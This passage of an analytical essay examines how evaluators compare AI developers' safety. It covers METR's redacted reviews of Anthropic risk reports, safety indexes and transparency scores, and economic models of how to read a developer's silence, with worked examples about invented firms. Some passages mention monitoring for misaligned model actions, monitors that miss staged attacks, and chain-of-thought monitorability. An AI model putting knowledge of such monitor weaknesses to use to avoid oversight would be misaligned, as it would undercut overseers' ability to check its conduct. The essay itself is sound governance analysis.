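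A company can also keep evidence private by leaving it out of the report instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but only summarised them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether it was appropriate to leave this material out. A developer that writes summaries will therefore show fewer redactions than one that writes a full report and blacks out parts of it, even if readers end up with the same information.

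In March and May, evidence from outside Anthropic's reports also influenced METR's conclusions. In March METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. In May it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

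Only released models have a public record, which affects comparisons between developers. If Alder's model has been on sale for two months and Birch's is still internal, an evaluator could reach a reassuring verdict on Alder but not on Birch, even if their private files are identical. The evaluator should therefore note how much of each verdict comes from experience after release.

In both reviews, METR also assessed a revised version of Anthropic's report, but it recommended that readers use its review of the original. An evaluator comparing developers needs to apply the same rule about revisions to all of them. If Alder can correct its report after reading the criticism and Birch cannot, Alder's report will look better argued for that reason alone.

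Anthropic announced narrower redaction terms three weeks before the two reports of November 5, but neither report came under them, probably because the work had begun in August. Readers therefore can't assume that the latest announced terms apply to the latest report.

### How METR disclosed what was missing

METR's acceleration assessment begins with a summary of how much Anthropic redacted, and quotes the company's reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A later table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal, and says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

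That last statement is particularly useful because, without it, readers could not tell whether METR had listed all the important gaps or only those Anthropic allowed it to mention.

Readers also know roughly what METR examined. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the assessment that lists measures of the early and late stages of training, the computing power used in each area, the company's own analyses of how far AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It also reported finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

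The summary states clearly that METR's conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but readers still cannot check that evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but readers cannot test it. They also could not use the finding to compare Anthropic with a rival. If another evaluator reported finding no bottlenecks at OpenAI, the two conclusions would sound identical, and outsiders could not tell whether the evaluators had looked for the same things.

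### Public evidence or deep access

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require technical standards enforced across the industry. People cannot begin to discuss such standards until they have a shared understanding of how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. An evaluator's verdict alone does not give them this understanding, because they would have to accept opaque judgement on questions that science has not settled. Under what she calls "evidence transparency", readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means.

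She expects companies to benefit too. Rivals find it socially and legally difficult to exchange safety methods privately, so they mostly learn from each other's papers and system cards, which rarely contain enough detail to copy the methods. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from faster progress. And if evaluators had to show their evidence and methods, readers could recognise lenient evaluators, so companies would gain less by choosing them.

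Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out complete transparency. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out the prompts and code, yet she still thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. Six weeks after she published this argument, METR published its acceleration assessment without most of its best evidence.

Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, so that at least one outside body understands its systems nearly as well as it does. The evaluators need enough expertise to know how tests go wrong and enough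 independence to criticise the company, so they should not, for example, own shares in it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but discloses that companies give it access to models and tokens to run them. Because it could lose that access, it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR's May review supports both arguments. METR found that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Someone with only the summary would have been unlikely to notice the mistake. Because METR published the criticism, everyone else could take it into account.

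Public evidence is even more valuable for a comparison than for a report on one company, because it lets readers correct for differences between evaluators. Suppose one evaluator examines 100 incidents at Alder and calls 6 of them serious, while a stricter one examines 100 at Birch and calls 12 serious. If both publish descriptions of the incidents, a reader can score all 200 by the same rule and might find 9 serious ones at each company. If they publish only the totals, Birch appears to have twice as many serious incidents, and readers cannot correct for the evaluators' different standards.

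Some companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than others. The company with the fastest research has the most to lose from publishing how it works, so a comparison of research speed will probably have the least public evidence about the developer that matters most. Evidence about monitoring gives away less about how to build a stronger model, although an attacker could exploit any weakness it reveals until the company fixes it. Cotra's approach is therefore easier to use for comparing safeguards than for comparing how much AI is speeding up each company's research.

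When an evaluator's right to publish is restricted, a developer may be able to block a comparison even if the evaluator had equally deep access to every developer. Suppose Birch has published that its monitor misses 12% of staged attacks, and Alder's private files show a rate of 20%. Publishing the sentence "Alder's monitor misses more attacks than Birch's" would reveal that Alder's rate is above 12%. If Alder can redact any non-public information, it can remove the sentence, and readers won't know that the evaluator was able to rank the two monitors.

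An evaluator should base its published comparisons on evidence it can show for every developer, and use confidential evidence to check them. If the confidential evidence contradicts the public ranking and the evaluator cannot explain why, it should withhold the ranking rather than publish one it believes is wrong. If a conclusion has to rest on confidential evidence, a second evaluator with the same access could score the same files independently, and the two could publish how often they agreed. Governments could also check the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full assessment and read it.

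### The minimum redaction statement

Courts already require a company to justify each redaction separately. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, restates the court's rules for keeping parts of a filing from the public. A party must list each passage it wants to hide, identify the legitimate interest at stake and the harm that disclosure would cause, and explain why a smaller redaction would not be enough. It must support these claims and, for the main filings, supply both redacted and unredacted copies.

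An AI evaluator usually cannot refuse a developer's request to keep evidence confidential, as a judge can, but it can ask the developer the questions a judge would ask and publish its own view of the answers. If even describing a withheld passage would reveal too much, the evaluator can give the category and number of passages instead.

In a report on several developers, the statement should have the same entries for each of them, including those that redacted nothing. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a blank means that a company had no rights, had rights and did not use them, or used them without the evaluator mentioning it. For the three invented developers, it might look like this:

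| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private material the evaluator used | Internal model, safety case, monitoring logs, incident records | Internal model, safety case | None |
| Rights the company held | Redaction in agreed categories; no veto, delay or withdrawal | Redaction of any non-public information, a ban on internal model results and a 30-day delay; no veto or withdrawal | None |
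| Rights the company used | Redacted 9 passages | Redacted 2 passages and enforced the ban; no delay | None |
| Company's reason | Details would help rivals train models | Details would help rivals and attackers | Not applicable |
| Evaluator's view | Justified for 7 passages, too broad for 2 | Justified for both passages, too broad for the ban | Not applicable |
| Conclusions that depend on missing material | Overall risk | None | None |
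| What public evidence alone supports | Ability of the public model | Ability of the public model | Ability of the public model |
| Changes to conclusions after company review | None | None | No company review |
| Comparisons missing from the report | Internal model against Birch's | Internal model against Alder's | None |

The last row shows that one company's restrictions can affect what is published about another. Alder was willing to let the evaluator publish a comparison of the two internal models, but Birch's ban prevented it.

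## Grading companies from public documents and surveys

An evaluator with no private access can compare companies by reading what they publish. Anyone can check this evidence, and no company can redact the conclusions. But each company chooses what to publish, so how much it discloses is likely to have a large effect on its grade.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how well it protects whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from system cards, company policies, research papers and news reports. They sent this evidence, along with the companies' survey answers, to seven outside experts in AI research and governance.

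Reviewers gave the companies letter grades only in domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers decided how much each one should count. The institute then converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
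|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI has a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text of the same report, because its score is 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ seems to require. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

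Averaging the domain averages gives some evidence more weight than other evidence. The information-sharing domain has ten indicators and the existential safety domain has four, but each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. An existential safety indicator therefore counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information-sharing indicator. Similarly, if two reviewers grade one domain and six grade another, each grade in the first counts three times as much as a grade in the second.

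Reviewers received a description of each letter grade. These descriptions set an absolute standard, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A. For information sharing, an A requires detailed and verifiable disclosures, full cooperation with outside evaluators and public support for stronger safety rules. A company that discloses everything but lobbies against regulation fits none of the descriptions, so reviewers have to decide whether the disclosure or the lobbying matters more.

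Some scales leave even more to judgement. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scores Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from 1 to 5 on what they disclose about monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. The paper acknowledges that it defines only the scores 1 and 5, and that two of its authors assigned the scores without testing whether independent raters would agree. A difference between a 3 and a 4 is therefore hard to interpret.

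### What a gap between two companies means

OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points. They have the same grade in three domains, and OpenAI is one step ahead in the other three (for example, a C against a C- for governance). Readers would need to know how much the reviewers disagreed about the lead to judge whether it might be due to a few reviewers' opinions.

Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their views of OpenAI's lead within a domain vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the lead is then 0.25 for one domain. If the errors in the six domains are independent, the standard error for the overall score is 0.10, and the lead is more than two and a half times as large. But if the same four people grade every domain, and each reviewer favours one company by the same amount in every domain, averaging across domains does not reduce the standard error.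 It stays at 0.25, about as large as the lead.

Readers cannot tell which of these cases is closer to the truth, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. It could publish the spread of grades in each domain, and the number of reviewers, without revealing who gave which grade.

A generally harsh reviewer is less of a problem, because they lower the grades of all the companies in a domain and so hardly change the gaps between them. Harshness matters more when comparing domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades, perhaps partly because its reviewers were stricter than those in other domains.

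When reviewers choose their own weights, their choices can change how the companies rank. Suppose two reviewers read the same evidence and agree that Alder deserves an A (4.0) for its benchmark results and a D (1.0) for its record of real incidents, and that Birch deserves a C+ (2.3) for both. Alder comes out ahead, 3.1 to 2.3, if the first reviewer gives the benchmarks 70% of the weight, and Birch comes out ahead, 2.3 to 1.9, if the second gives the incidents 70%.

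Reviewers can also count a factor against one company and not another. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They may have had good reason, since reports had linked Anthropic's model to a strike on a school in Iran that killed many civilians. Experts can respond to such facts when a fixed formula can't, but readers then can't tell how much of the gap between two companies' grades comes from the companies' conduct and how much from what caught the reviewers' attention.

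Earlier scores give some support to the order of the top three companies. In the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76, the same order as in the latest edition but with slightly larger gaps. Chance is unlikely to produce the same order every time, but a bias could, because the institute keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next and made few changes to the panel for the latest one.

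### Companies that answered and companies that did not

The five companies that answered the survey average 1.83, and the four that did not average 0.58. The gap of 1.25 points is more than a full letter grade, but it doesn't isolate the effect of not answering, because companies with better practices have more to report and so more reason to answer. Four of the five respondents had published a safety framework, compared with one of the four others. Reviewers would have given them credit for this even without a survey.

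The three highest-scoring companies also account for much of the gap. Without them, the remaining respondents, Meta and Z.ai, average 1.10, and the gap shrinks to 0.52. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01.

xAI might seem to provide a better test, because it had answered earlier surveys and then stopped. Its score fell from 1.23 in summer 2025 to 0.65 a year later. But other things changed too. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors, and the institute had just added an indicator for serious incidents.

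Answering the survey directly affects the grade because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A on this indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score. The 0.07 is about 5% of the gap in overall score between the two groups.

Survey answers may affect grades more indirectly than directly, because reviewers also use them as evidence for other indicators. Meta does not publish its full whistleblowing policy, but reviewers learned from its answers which concerns the policy covers and whom it protects. Answers can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and a company can avoid such an admission by not responding. Respondents can also skip questions, and the institute tells them not to include confidential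 information because it publishes the answers.

A small experiment would measure how much the survey answers affect the grades. The institute could give the answers to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and withhold them from the rest. Any consistent difference between the two groups' grades for the same company would come from the answers, not from the company's practices.

### Different laws and business models

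The available evidence also depends on where a company is based. American companies often publish voluntary safety commitments, whereas Chinese companies more often work under government standards, some of them still in draft. The institute does not consider it obvious whether companies are more likely to follow voluntary commitments or government standards. It therefore gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain, from binding national laws to policy guidance. It also listed relevant provisions of the EU's code of practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, not as a scoring rule. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works at Renmin University of China.

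This background helps reviewers interpret the evidence, but some of the indicators suit companies in certain countries better. Half of the indicators for information sharing record whether a company took part in a voluntary scheme or endorsed a public statement. One of these schemes is a reporting process set up by the G7. According to the grading sheets, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are not based in a G7 country, but the indicator still applies to them. Readers cannot tell whether reviewers ignored it in those cases.

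The background may also raise some grades for reasons unrelated to a company's own efforts. According to the institute, the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than independent safety leadership. Comparing Z.ai with Mistral therefore partly means comparing two systems of regulation.

Mistral objected to its grade on other grounds, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about the indicator for preventing users from removing safeguards through further training, because such removal is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. However, customers can also choose to add no controls, so a lower grade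 may reflect a real danger. Mistral had also not published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a failure unrelated to releasing weights.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could lower all the grades without changing their order. But it could also favour companies whose leaders speak openly about such risks, since that is one of the indicators.

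### Scoring written commitments

A narrower method is to score only what companies have promised in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, on behalf of the nonprofit SaferAI. The study divides risk management into four equally weighted dimensions and 65 criteria, each with a fixed weight. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, for a practice the framework never mentions, to 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

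Two researchers assigned the first scores and two others checked them for consistency. The published study includes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores rather than accept or reject the whole ranking.

| | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
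| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best-practice ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A hypothetical framework combining the best commitment any company has made on each criterion would score three times the median. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

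Fixed weights still reflect somebody's judgement, but readers can use the published table to test how much they matter. If risk identification counted double, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.6%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. Neither order is therefore robust. Readers can't make the same check on the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers don't write down the weights they use.

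The order of Meta and Google DeepMind also differed between the two assessments. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly ahead because its commitments were more explicit, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework domain but let its reviewers weight them, and the reviewers put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C-). The weights may not be the only reason for the reversal, since both companies had updated their frameworks by then.

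A high score means that a company has promised a lot in writing, but it may not keep those promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. A careful company may also score low because it writes little down. The scores do not measure the quality of a commitment, so a company that sets its danger threshold far too high can get full credit for having a threshold.

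California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which may bring companies' conduct closer to their promises. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer language, which would lower their scores even if their conduct stayed the same.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses this, but a reader may still want a second opinion on that score. Anthropic's results in the study and the AI Safety Index are based on different commitments. Its 34% in the study is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Index reviewers graded Anthropic after the change, and one of them complained that the company had retreated from its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

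### Scoring disclosure alone

Stanford's transparency index is narrower still in one respect, because it measures only whether a company has disclosed something. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics including training data, energy use, safety tests and user numbers. The average score was about 41. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

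Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed in 89.4% of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. They initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, while Amazon (39) and OpenAI (35) are only 4 points apart. Unlike the AI Safety Index, this index reports how often its scorers disagreed.

Public evidence is also easy to miss. Six companies did not submit a report on their own practices, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. When an evaluator finds nothing from a company on a subject, the company may still have published something.

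The companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54, and the six others averaged 25. As with the survey, this gap does not show how much taking part raised a company's score. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all wrote reports, and without them the average for report writers is about 37. Anthropic wrote no report but scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote one.

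Wan and colleagues provide better evidence of the effect than the AI Safety Index does, because they sent every company its initial scores and let it respond. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average after the companies clarified, corrected or added disclosures, though a few of the changes came from making the scoring more consistent. One round of correspondence can therefore raise a company's score by almost as much as Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI.

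Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the revised ones are stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the drop in the average score does not show by how much.

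Most of what the transparency index measures has little to do with catastrophic risk. Only ten of its indicators are about the model's risks and the measures to reduce them. Anthropic leads OpenAI overall, but each satisfies seven of these ten. Google is 2 points ahead of Amazon overall but satisfies only three of the ten, compared with Amazon's five. An evaluator interested in risk should use these indicators rather than the total score.

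### What the scores can say about risk

Five companies appear in all three projects.

| | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 | Safety-framework score | Transparency index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

(In one passage, the transparency paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit its averages.)

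All three projects rank Anthropic first and xAI last, but they order the other three companies differently. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would be, because the projects rely on many of the same kinds of documents and the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators. A company that documents its work well will tend to do well in all three, whatever its internal practices are.

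The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing can look the same as one that never tests them, so an evaluator needs explicit rules for scoring missing evidence. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft. It warns that its benchmarks probably understate real harm and that, by focusing on documents, it may undervalue a company's safety culture.

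None of the three scores fully reflects how dangerous a company's models would be without precautions. Suppose Alder's models would cause 100 units of expected harm without precautions, and its precautions prevent 80% of that. Birch's much weaker models would cause 10 units, and Birch takes no precautions. Alder deserves far better grades but still poses twice the risk, 20 units to Birch's 10. Mistral could therefore pose less risk than Anthropic, whose models are much more capable, even though Mistral ranks last in the AI Safety Index.

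The AI Safety Index comes closest to assessing risk, because its reviewers consider incidents and test results as well as promises. It can support a claim that informed experts found more public evidence of responsible conduct at Anthropic than at xAI, but not that OpenAI is safer than Google DeepMind, particularly since both have a C+ for risk assessment. The framework scores are most useful for deciding what an auditor should check, and the transparency index for finding out what outsiders can check without one.

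A disclosure can be hard to use in a comparison when only one company has made it. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to internal use of its models, and it said the tests were complete only "after some period of broad internal use". An evaluator should put the same question to the other companies before marking OpenAI down for this.

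## What to conclude when a developer discloses little

Even if an evaluator asks every developer the same question, some will not answer. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the missing answers, and this choice alone can determine which company scores best.

### Four rules for missing evidence

Suppose an evaluator checks whether two developers, Alder and Birch, follow ten safety practices, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. Alder discloses this for eight of the practices, and it follows six of those. Birch discloses it for only three and follows all three.

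| Rule for undisclosed practices | Alder | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | 60% | 30% | Alder |
| Leave them out | 75% | 100% | Birch |
| Use a best estimate (here, that companies follow half of them) | 70% | 65% | Alder |
| Report the full range | 60–80% | 30–100% | Neither |

The rules differ only in what they assume about q, the share of undisclosed practices that a company really follows. If a company shows that it follows m of n practices and discloses nothing about u others, then:

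share followed = (m + q × u) ÷ n

Scoring undisclosed practices as failures sets q to 0. Leaving them out of the score sets q to the company's rate on the practices it did disclose, which is 75% for Alder and 100% for Birch. A best estimate bases q on other evidence, and the full range allows any value from 0 to 1.

Scoring silence as failure rewards companies for publishing evidence of good practice, since Birch gains 10 points for each further practice it can show. But it gives them no reason to admit a failure, because an admitted failure and silence both score zero. It also misleads anyone who takes the score as a description of what the company does, such as an insurer who concludes from Birch's 30% that it neglects seven practices. SaferAI's first ratings gave xAI zero out of five. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024), SaferAI's founder,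 Siméon Campos, said this was because xAI had published almost nothing about risk management. The zero therefore reflected what xAI had published at least as much as what it did.

Giving a developer zero for information it does not disclose is accurate if the score measures disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero for the usage data in its training because Google did not disclose it. Scoring it this way requires no guess about the data.

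Leaving practices that lack evidence out of a company's score rewards selective publishing. Alder could raise its score from 75% to 100% by hiding its two failures. Customers are the most likely to be misled, because Birch's perfect score appears to describe the whole company but covers only three practices. Leaving these practices out is reasonable only if the reason the evidence is missing is unrelated to what it would show, for instance if the evaluator ran out of time and chose at random which practices to check.

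A best estimate is the most useful option for a reader who has to decide now, but it rewards silence from any company that is doing worse than the evaluator assumes. At a q of 50%, Birch gets 5 points for each practice it doesn't disclose and none for a practice it admits to neglecting. Readers may also mistake the estimate for a measurement. In this example, the two companies are level if q is 60% and Birch is ahead if q is higher, so an evaluator who cannot tell 50% from 70% cannot rank them.

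Reporting the full range misleads the fewest readers, although some will assume that the truth lies near the middle, which for Birch means assuming that it follows half of the undisclosed practices. The range also gives a company with bad news little reason to disclose it, since Birch can keep quoting its maximum of 100%. But the range shows how much more evidence would settle the ranking. If Birch revealed that it neglects five of the remaining seven practices, its maximum would fall to 50%, and Alder would be ahead whether or not Birch follows the other two. If Birch showed that it follows six of the seven, its minimum would be 90%, above Alder's maximum.

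### Reasons to disclose or an accurate estimate

When a developer discloses little, an evaluator can score it by best guess or give it a bad score for insufficient access. Buck Shlegeris describes this choice as "incentive compatibility vs calibration". An evaluator that uses its best guess aims for calibration, meaning that companies do follow about 70% of the practices to which it gives a 70% chance. But a developer that is doing surprisingly badly is then better off hiding it. Giving bad scores for insufficient access is incentive compatible, because it makes disclosure the better option for a company. But outsiders cannot take those scores at face value, and the company can reply that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. Shlegeris thinks this reply works especially well on the company's own employees and on others with private information.

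His example is AI Lab Watch, which lost credibility with some of Google DeepMind's staff because it gave Google a low security rating. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), a commenter wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic, and much more experience protecting assets. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the project, shared this impression. He explained that it was hard to capture how good a company's security was with objective criteria and public information, and asked for criteria that would reflect what Google did well. A reader who wanted to know which company was easiest to steal from would therefore have learned more by asking him than by reading his scores.

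Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. The July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025) gives Google DeepMind 5% for its preparations for extreme security, Anthropic 3% and five other companies 0%. The standard is very demanding, since it asks companies to prepare to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions. Readers still can't tell how much of each low score reflects weak security and how much reflects a lack of disclosure. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

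Google DeepMind made a similar complaint about other ratings in 2025, when a spokesperson told TIME that recent reports did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account. Campos replied, in effect, that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. He also criticised it for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information. Both Google DeepMind and Campos could be right. Stein-Perlman advises in *AI companies' commitments* that a company that identifies a good action should also announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is taking it.

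Shlegeris suspects that it will be hard to get people to accept assessments that assume the worst, but thinks it may be worth trying. One way to do this without distorting the estimate is to assume the worst only when deciding how to treat a developer. For example, a government could buy only from developers that demonstrably follow at least 60% of the practices. Alder would qualify and Birch would not, which would give Birch a strong reason to disclose more without requiring anyone to believe that it follows only three practices out of ten.

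### When silence reveals bad news

To choose a value for q, the evaluator has to decide what to infer from a developer's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, readers can infer the worst. Suppose five developers have filters that block 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of harmful requests, and readers know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody publishes, readers expect 70% from each, so the developers at 80% and 90% gain by publishing. The average of the three silent developers is now 60%, so the one at 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 55%, so the developer at 60% publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and readers can infer that its filter blocks 50%. Economists call this process unravelling.

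The inference that a silent developer has poor results holds only if companies tell the truth, publishing costs nothing and readers know the evidence exists. Sellers in real markets often stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of three key theoretical issues in the field.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Ronald Dye (1985) argued that managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings, such as earnings forecasts, because outsiders may not know whether they have any to disclose. The same reasoning applies to the filters. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels, and only one of each pair has tested its filter. The five untested developers have no results to publish, and their average is 70%. If the tested developers at 50% and 60%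 also stay silent, the average of all seven silent developers is about 66%. The tested developer at 70% therefore still publishes, but the one at 60% has no reason to. Five of the seven silent developers are hiding nothing, so readers who assumed the worst about all seven would be wrong about most of them. Readers who assumed that silence meant nothing would be slightly too generous to the group and much too generous to the two that are hiding bad results.

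An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal by asking whether a company has run a test, even if the company won't share the result. If readers knew which five developers had tested their filters, the two with poor results could not hide them by staying silent. But a company may avoid running a test so that it can truthfully say it has no result, so the evaluator should count not running an important test as a failure in itself.

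Unravelling can also stop when publishing harms the developer, as the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. In the example of the five developers who have all tested their filters, suppose that publishing helps attackers or rivals enough to harm a company as much as losing 12 points of reputation would. The developers at 80% and 90% still publish. The one at 70% would be left with the equivalent of 58 points, which is worse than the 60% that readers expect from the three silent developers, so it stays silent although its filter is better than they assume. This probably matters most for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences is useful to thieves. A low estimate of Google's security based on its silence was therefore especially likely to be wrong.

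A company may also stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a model in which such a company stays silent if it dislikes risk and disclosure is the riskier choice. For example, a developer that reports 4,000 blocked attempts to get help with weapons cannot be sure whether readers will admire the filter or worry about the AI model.

Heavier penalties for nondisclosure don't always lead to more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about. The result may not apply to safety scorecards, because a low grade compensates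 nobody, but it would be relevant to a law that let customers sue a developer for concealing a risk.

A demanding assessment can also leave readers with less information than a simple one. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a profit-maximising certifier, which does best when only some sellers learn their own quality. In that situation, Dye expects some of the informed sellers to hide what they know. A regulator trying to inform the market as fully as possible would choose a less precise certificate, because more sellers would get one and buyers could infer more from a seller's silence. Likewise, an evaluator might tell readers more with a short test that every developer accepts than with a deep audit that half of them refuse.

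### How people read silence

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious enough, and experiments suggest that many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback, so senders gained by withholding it. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

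In the filter example, if readers expected 65% from any silent developer, developers at 50% and 60% would gain by staying silent. Readers of AI safety reports are likely to be at least as trusting as the receivers in the game, since they seldom get feedback that might correct them. It may be years before a serious attacker tests a company's filter, and a reader who judged it too generously would never find out. But silence is harder to interpret in the AI industry than it was in the game, because a company may have no results or a good reason to keep them private.

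A VoxEU article argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For an evaluator, this means stating which questions the company declined to answer and what the evaluator infers from that. If a table just has a blank cell, readers have to draw their own inference, and many will judge the company too generously.

### What unsolicited credit ratings show

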